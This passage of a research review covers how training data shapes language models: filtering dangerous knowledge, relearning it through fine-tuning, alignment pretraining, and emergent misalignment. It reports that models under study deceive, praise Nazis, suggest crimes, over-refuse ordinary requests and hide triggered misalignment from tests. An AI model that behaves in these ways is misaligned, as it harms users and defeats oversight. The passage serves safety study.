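Unless the threshold is set high enough to miss more than a fifth of the dangerous documents, the filter removes more harmless documents than dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search has the same problem. On a labelled test set in which over a third of the documents were about the target subject, it found 98 per cent of them, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on the subject. That percentage must be much lower on ordinary web pages, where the subject is far rarer.

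Discarding harmless documents can deprive a model of useful knowledge. The keyword list included "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which are common in ordinary medical research. Filters can also miss dangerous documents. A low percentage of missed documents is not reassuring in itself, because experiments on deliberate tampering have found that a small, fixed number of malicious documents can affect models of very different sizes.

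### Models that never studied the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The keyword search alone removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. They used some of the remaining text twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

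The team measured knowledge of the subject with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version, while random guessing should score 25. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the team presented each answer separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

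| Filter in pretraining, then midtraining | Target subject, options shown | Target subject, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords, then keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

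Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points, and adding the classifier recovered some or nearly all of this. Two filtered models scored higher on average than the unfiltered one, but mainly because of a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, so this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. These tests could also miss losses in narrower subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect.

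How much knowledge the filters appear to have removed depends on the version of the test. The filters in the table removed 42 to 50 per cent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown together, and at least 84 per cent when the answers were scored separately. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which no biology filter would remove. On the 405 dropped questions, the model with the strictest filter still scored 49 per cent. Someone who saw only that result could conclude that the filter had failed.

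### A good classifier that made a poor filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. Accuracy on the WMDP questions was 33.7 per cent for the unfiltered model and 30.8 per cent for the filtered one. These scores are 8.7 and 5.8 points above chance, which gives the 33 per cent reduction that the paper reports. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

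The team had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so it used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 penalises both missed documents and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second stage after the small classifier. A model trained on data filtered in these two stages scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score. The researchers suggest that real web pages differed too much from the machine-written documents they had used to test the classifiers, which would be a distribution shift in the filter. Developers therefore cannot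 infer what a model lacks from the accuracy of the classifier that screened its data, and have to train a model and test it.

### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and give users access to dangerous knowledge it learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested whether fine-tuning could also add knowledge that filtering had kept a model from learning.

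O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the target subject. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored well below the unfiltered model. The team also tested models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when the subject comes up. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, much as a business might fine-tune a model on its own documents, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject.

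However, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run a short attack could run a longer one cheaply. They expect good training documents to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. This would not hinder an attacker who already had such documents.

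An attacker may not need to train a filtered model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they had learned general reading and reasoning skills from the rest of their training data. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text in the prompt.

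The team also added machine-written documents with false information about the subject to the midtraining text. Although they had full control of the data, they wrongly expected this to suppress the knowledge more strongly. It often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because the false documents still made the models familiar with the vocabulary and helped them to guess.

When the paper appeared, Stephen Casper, one of its two lead authors, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In autumn 2026 the other lead author, Kyle O'Brien, wrote on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper may have been too optimistic (O'Brien, 2026). In 2025 he thought that a model with a search tool would add little to what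 a person could find by searching. He now gets a great deal of help from AI agents in his own work, and no longer considers that argument safe to rely on. O'Brien's later view fits the experiments better, because they showed that both fine-tuning and a supplied text could restore at least part of the ability.

### Finer ways to remove a subject

Removing whole documents is imprecise. A news report about a war may include two sentences on a disease spreading among refugees, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or remove the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead had a classifier judge every token in context, since "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program.

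The experiments used two methods to keep the model from learning medical content. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. Models can learn even from small fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

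The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve biology, a closely related subject that a developer would want to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than removing documents.

The effect of both kinds of filtering increased with model size. Rathi and Radford measured it by how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to dividing the compute by more than 7,000, and removing documents was equivalent to dividing it by about 30. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

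The figure of 7,000 comes from comparing two pretraining runs. An attacker starts from a finished model that already handles language well, so relearning medicine would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much effort. The researchers measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. Compared with RMU, a standard method of unlearning (suppressing knowledge in a finished model), recovery at 1.8 billion parameters took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, but only 1.5 times as many after document removal.

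That last result is much less favourable to document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* was. The two studies differ in subject, model size, the post-training method used for comparison and the measure of recovery, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they make it hard to forecast how long a filter would protect a new model.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this made the models somewhat worse at everything else. Larger models were less affected by losing the extra text because they learned more from what was left.

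The two kinds of filtering also had different side effects. The researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. A model trained after document removal refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Both methods removed medicine from the training text, so knowing which subject was missing would not have been enough to predict this difference.

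Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models could easily recognise words they had not been trained on. But the models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Virology helps people design vaccines, so a model trained without it is no use to a laboratory that needs that knowledge. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative that Anthropic developed with the research firm AE Studio. The researchers added a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology, only the virology group could change, and the developer could later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run produced 16 possible versions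 of the model.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. The test measured how well the models predicted text, so it does not show what they could do in practice. Anthropic has not used the method in a released model, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

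### What developers say they filter

Several large developers say they filter dangerous material, but few give details. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and found that none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, how, or with what result. In a typical statement, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for that month's open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep their pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

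In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability and planned to publish the parameters by 4 November (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters, 2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a fuller account in Ukrainian, explains that Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and tried to preserve general programming skill.

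On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures. It still outperformed Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien called the results weak, and they show that removing a subject can achieve little when the ability rests on other skills. A model that programs well already has most of what it needs to find mistakes in programs. Anyone who inferred from what the developer had removed that the model could not hack would have been badly wrong.

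Other developers emphasise how a model responds to dangerous requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states in its abstract that Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures are useful to someone who runs the model as released, but they do not measure how much dangerous knowledge it has or show how it would respond after someone fine-tuned it.

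### From missing data to missing abilities

If a subject consists of precise facts found in few documents, and the filter removed most of those documents, a developer who knows this can predict fairly reliably that the model will do much worse on questions about those facts than an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. All three teams found this. The size of the drop is harder to predict, since it ranged from a third of the measured knowledge to nearly all of it.

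It is also hard to predict what the model will do instead. Rathi and Radford's filtered models rarely admitted ignorance when asked medical questions. One stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and another fluently named cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A filtered model that cannot give correct advice may therefore still give advice that sounds plausible. That may be acceptable when the subject is weapons, but it would be dangerous if the filter had removed ordinary medicine by mistake.

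The prediction becomes weaker as models improve. One reader of O'Brien's work objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics, and that only removing those subjects or weakening its reasoning could prevent this. *Deep Ignorance* cannot show whether this is right, because its models were small, had no assistant training and answered only factual questions. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering may work less well on models larger than those they tested, if large models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. Their classifier also removes text about a subject, which may not be the same as the text that teaches the ability.

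A list of removed documents is therefore useful evidence about what a model has not memorised. Before claiming that the model cannot help with a task, a developer would also have to test it with search tools, with relevant documents in the prompt and after further training. Those tests would cover only the attacks the testers tried.

Filtering appears even less dependable for general tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. They cite experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it.

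## Experiments on how the training text shapes a model's conduct

Researchers have also tried to influence a model's general conduct, such as whether it insults people or deceives its developers, by changing the examples of conduct in its training text. They can remove bad examples, add good ones, or keep the bad ones and label them as bad.

The approach goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). At the time, developers corrected a model's conduct almost entirely after pretraining. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. The method that worked best was conditional training, in which they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score. When they prompted the trained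 model with the "good" marker, it produced text like the sentences marked "good".

When the models wrote without a prompt, the classifier's average probability of toxicity was 1.41 per cent after ordinary pretraining and 0.11 per cent after conditional training. The team also tried to stop models from revealing personal information and from writing untidy Python code. Filtering out the worst documents ranked first or second on all three tasks, but on the personal information and Python tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

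Korbak and colleagues found that models revealed less personal information when the markers were present from the start of training. Models that read ordinary text for the first half of training, and only then got the markers, revealed about 1.4 times as much as a model that had them throughout. Models that got the markers after nine tenths of training revealed about 1.8 times as much. But the team judged the models' output with the same classifiers that had scored the training text, which probably makes the results look better than they are. An automated search for harmful prompts also found worse ones in each of its ten rounds, whichever training method the team had used.

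### What models read about AI

Classifiers can recognise insults fairly easily, but deceiving developers and seeking power are harder to recognise. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AIs that do both, from film villains to the subjects of safety research. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, so it may behave like the AIs described in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

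Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They define a model's alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to play a particular character, such as an AI assistant. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion more in midtraining.

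The team trained the first model on the unfiltered text. For the second, it removed documents that contained a name such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and the team repeated some of the rest to replace what was lost. It trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one set of these documents the AI takes the misaligned option, and in the other it takes the aligned one. Both sets explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

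To measure the result, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on publications about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts. The team held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, by writing no documents for them.

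All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
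| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding aligned stories reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and most of the reduction remained after post-training. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained models' rates of misaligned choices on the article questions fell to 34, 28, 21 and 9 per cent, in the order of the table. The aligned stories lowered the average score on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the team added them.

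### How much the result can bear

The unfiltered model made misaligned choices 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so its result is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave. It may have learned little about which option an AI would choose. The aligned stories clearly gave the model a preference, but one between two written options may not carry over to a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't perform.

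Tice and colleagues also built the added documents from the test questions, writing roughly 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents for each question. Results on the held-out questions show that the model had not just memorised answers, but these questions are a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on similar themes. Other positive material worked much less well. One variant used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The team suspects that the novels contained too much plot and scenery, or were too unlike the test situations.

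Each condition was trained only once, because one model cost about $35,000. The published error ranges reflect only variation in prompt wording and option order. The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is very unlikely to be due to the random seed, but the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could be, particularly as it did not appear on the held-out questions.

The hardest result to explain is that the model trained on stories about misaligned AIs ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model, at 27 against 41 per cent, so reading about bad AIs does not simply produce bad AIs. The outcome also depended on when the model read the stories. In two further runs, Tice and colleagues added them only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. These base models chose the misaligned option 67 and 74 per cent of the time, well above chance, and still did so about 47 per cent of the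 time after post-training. These runs used about a tenth as many added tokens, so timing may not be the only cause of the difference. Even so, someone who knew only that a developer had added misaligned stories could not have predicted whether they would make the finished model more or less misaligned.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the same hypothesis. According to a later paper's summary, the effects of the midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and there was no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and tasks.

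### Why some toxic text may help

Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training corrects bad behaviour more easily when a model has seen it often. They take the idea from Li, Chen and colleagues, who tested it on toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Li and Chen's team trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They trained two models at each of six proportions.

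Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the entanglement E runs from 0, when a concept overlaps with no other, to 1, when it shares its direction with another. If toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model gets worse at medicine. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to store, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the team added more examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers also identified toxic text from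 the activations slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which pushes the activations away from the toxicity direction while the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
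|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions considerably more than the clean model's. The toxic text hardly improved the results of supervised fine-tuning.

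The advantage of steering peaked when 4chan text made up about 10 per cent of the training data, then shrank. Li and colleagues chose that share because it did best on these tests, which somewhat exaggerates the benefit. They also tried an automated attack that searches for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of requests to the clean model and 38.5 per cent of requests to the 4chan model. Without steering, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against both.

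### A dose-response curve for images

If nobody corrects the unwanted behaviour later, more bad examples in the training data produce more bad output. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured this in *No Safe Dose*, using models that generate images from text. They varied the share of unsafe training images, such as violent or sexual ones, and kept the model's design and the length of training the same. Each model then generated 10,000 images, and nine tenths of the prompts were designed to elicit unsafe ones.

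| Unsafe images in about 8 million | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. It was also useful for prediction. A straight line between the first two points gives 18.6 per cent unsafe output at a dose of 0.6 per cent, and a model trained at that dose produced 18.4 per cent on a smaller set of prompts. Training that model for twice as long, which doubled its exposure to each unsafe image, raised the figure only to 18.8 per cent. A second training run with a different seed reproduced the main results to within 0.4 points.

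The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe images in a training set of 8 million, 20.6 per cent of the model's output was unsafe. With the same 96,000 in a set of 1 million, the figure was 26.2 per cent. A subject's share of the unsafe images was a poorer guide to how much it added to unsafe output. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images in the original collection but accounted for 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that unsafe images added, while nudity, with a smaller share, accounted for 1.8.

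Friedrich and colleagues removed every image labelled unsafe from an image generator's training data, but 16.6 per cent of its output was still unsafe. To check whether the filter had missed some, they kept only images that four classifiers all accepted, and the figure fell to 13.6 per cent. When they used real photographs instead of machine-made pictures, it rose to 23.1 per cent. They conclude that the model can combine safe parts into unsafe scenes. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red paint separately may be able to draw a stabbing. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the figure to 9.6 per cent.

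Every model became less safe after the team fine-tuned it on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output from the model that had seen no unsafe images rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, about the level of the 5 per cent model before fine-tuning. The researchers think the models had become better at drawing in general, including drawing what the harmful prompts described. The cleanest model remained the safest, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

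With harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time, whatever their training data. A company that tested its model only on such prompts would have seen no benefit from filtering.

### When to introduce the examples

Developers can delete harmful text from a language model's training data or rewrite it as a lesson. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied when to introduce the rewritten text. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. After 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, they added harmful passages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, along with harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs they also scattered a special marker through harmful text. They trained a fourth model only on safe text, as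 if a filter had removed everything harmful.

With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Starting the lessons after 20 or 60 per cent of training gave the safest results, both before and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals, models that had started the lessons at around 20 per cent stayed safest.

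The ranking changed with a different generation method, which keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards those that the model rates as likely to be followed by the harm marker. This method worked best when the model had seen the marker from the beginning of training, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant. Against attacks that use specially optimised strings, however, it worked better when the marker was introduced later. A forecast of the model's safety would therefore have to specify how people will generate text with it and what kind of attack to expect.

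An earlier start also means more rewritten text, so the experiment changes the amount and the timing together. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing itself matters because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. But the same pattern would appear if safety were highest at some intermediate amount. The starting point made little difference to general ability, since the four models' average scores on standard tests were within two points of each other.

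### What later training can undo

Later training may contradict what the documents taught a model. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

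The documents then determined how the model behaved when the motives conflicted. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90 per cent of cases, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who questioned the model would have missed the change.

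The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the charter's seven rules, a model trained on the documents followed the other two in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without them. In a smaller model, the documents raised the figure only from 26 to 37 per cent. Most of these results come from one run each in a simple setting, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

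In *Alignment Pretraining*, fine-tuning the models on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions left their rates of misaligned choices roughly unchanged. But fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice made all four models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the aligned stories.

### When removing or adding text is more predictable

Removing text gives the more predictable result when the unwanted output depends on particular content and the developer will not train the model much further. The image experiments show this for nudity, and *Deep Ignorance* shows it for specialised facts. Even then, developers can predict which of two models will be safer but not how much unsafe output will remain, because that depends on what the model can work out from the remaining training data.

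Filtering is less useful for getting a model to choose well in a difficult situation, because it removes bad examples without adding good ones. On personality questions, the filtered model of Tice and colleagues gave answers closer to random than the other models did, probably because it had read so little about how an AI behaves. Filtering also added little once the good examples were there. In base models trained on the aligned stories, it lowered misaligned choices on the article questions from 9 to 4 per cent, but after post-training the rates for the two versions were 12 and 11 per cent.

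Adding good examples is the better choice when developers can describe the situations they care about, show the right action in them, and keep later training consistent with those examples. Under those conditions, it has helped fairly consistently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Anthropic combined 41 million tokens of documents explaining a model's intended behaviour with sets of 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. The combination beat fine-tuning alone at every size. The result is much harder to predict when the situations are unfamiliar or the later examples conflict, as the charter experiment showed.

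The effect of adding bad examples is the hardest to predict, because it can reverse depending on the amount, the timing and the method of correction. Li and colleagues advise developers who want to try this to find the right amount by experiment.

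## Experiments in which narrow supervised fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Since 2025, researchers have found many small, uniform fine-tuning sets that change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. A fine-tuning set is usually small enough for people to choose and read every example, which is impossible with pretraining text, but this control does not guarantee that they can predict the finished model's behaviour.

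### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the assistant did not warn about them (Dubiński, Betley et al., *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call such broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment.

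Betley's team also trained two control models. One learned from similar requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but with prompts in which users requested it for educational purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned in the team's tests, so the same code had different effects depending on why the user wanted it.

The standard test has eight open-ended prompts, such as "hey I feel bored". The model answers each one many times, and another language model scores the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used this test on four model families. The table gives average scores, where higher means more aligned.

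| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score, by between 26 and 51 points. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning itself probably caused part of their drop.

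Narrow fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment in fields other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, and is also harder to catch when checking examples by hand.

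Smaller models show the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after training on good advice in the same fields.

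Language models wrote most of the examples in these experiments, and it is less clear whether human writing has the same effect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those most closely connected with the misaligned behaviour, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused broad misalignment. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most popular ones, but both had some effect. The chemistry examples were questions and answers, unlike the web pages, so the form of the text may matter more than who wrote it.

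### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Diluting bad training examples with good ones does not always prevent misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when three quarters of the answers were insecure.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that mixing harmless data into the training set can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the misaligned share of answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. With only 20 per cent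 insecure code in the mixture, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the prompts in the insecure examples.

The team calls this conditional misalignment, and also produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. In one training set, 80 per cent of the recipes were normal and 20 per cent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

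Under the coding instruction, the average rate of misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data. On some individual questions, though, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and this pattern held when the team trained six models at each of the key proportions. The average was easier to predict than the results on individual questions, as is also the case for test scores as models get larger.

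Further training on good examples can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had made misaligned with insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned similar models on as many as 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations and could still bring the misalignment back with a prompt that looked like a coding task. A developer who repeated only the original test after this training would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

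In a retest of the educational control, GPT-4.1 trained on that set behaved well on the standard questions but showed significant misalignment when the prompt said the task was for educational purposes. This matters in practice because developers, including Anthropic, use a similar technique called inoculation prompting. They add a statement to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn to behave badly without being asked. In the experiments, inoculation prompting prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but later prompts that resembled the added statement could still trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker when the model being trained had written the training examples itself, or when the examples included reasoning.

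### The same breadth from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in four fields. Training in many of these fields made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had not been through safety training, although safety training had made no clear difference when the team fine-tuned GPT-4o.

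This finding rules out one simple explanation of emergent misalignment, that a model copies something from the thousands of harmful texts in its fine-tuning set, because reinforcement learning supplies only scores. The team therefore suspects that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. The written reasoning of the misaligned models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or similar characters.

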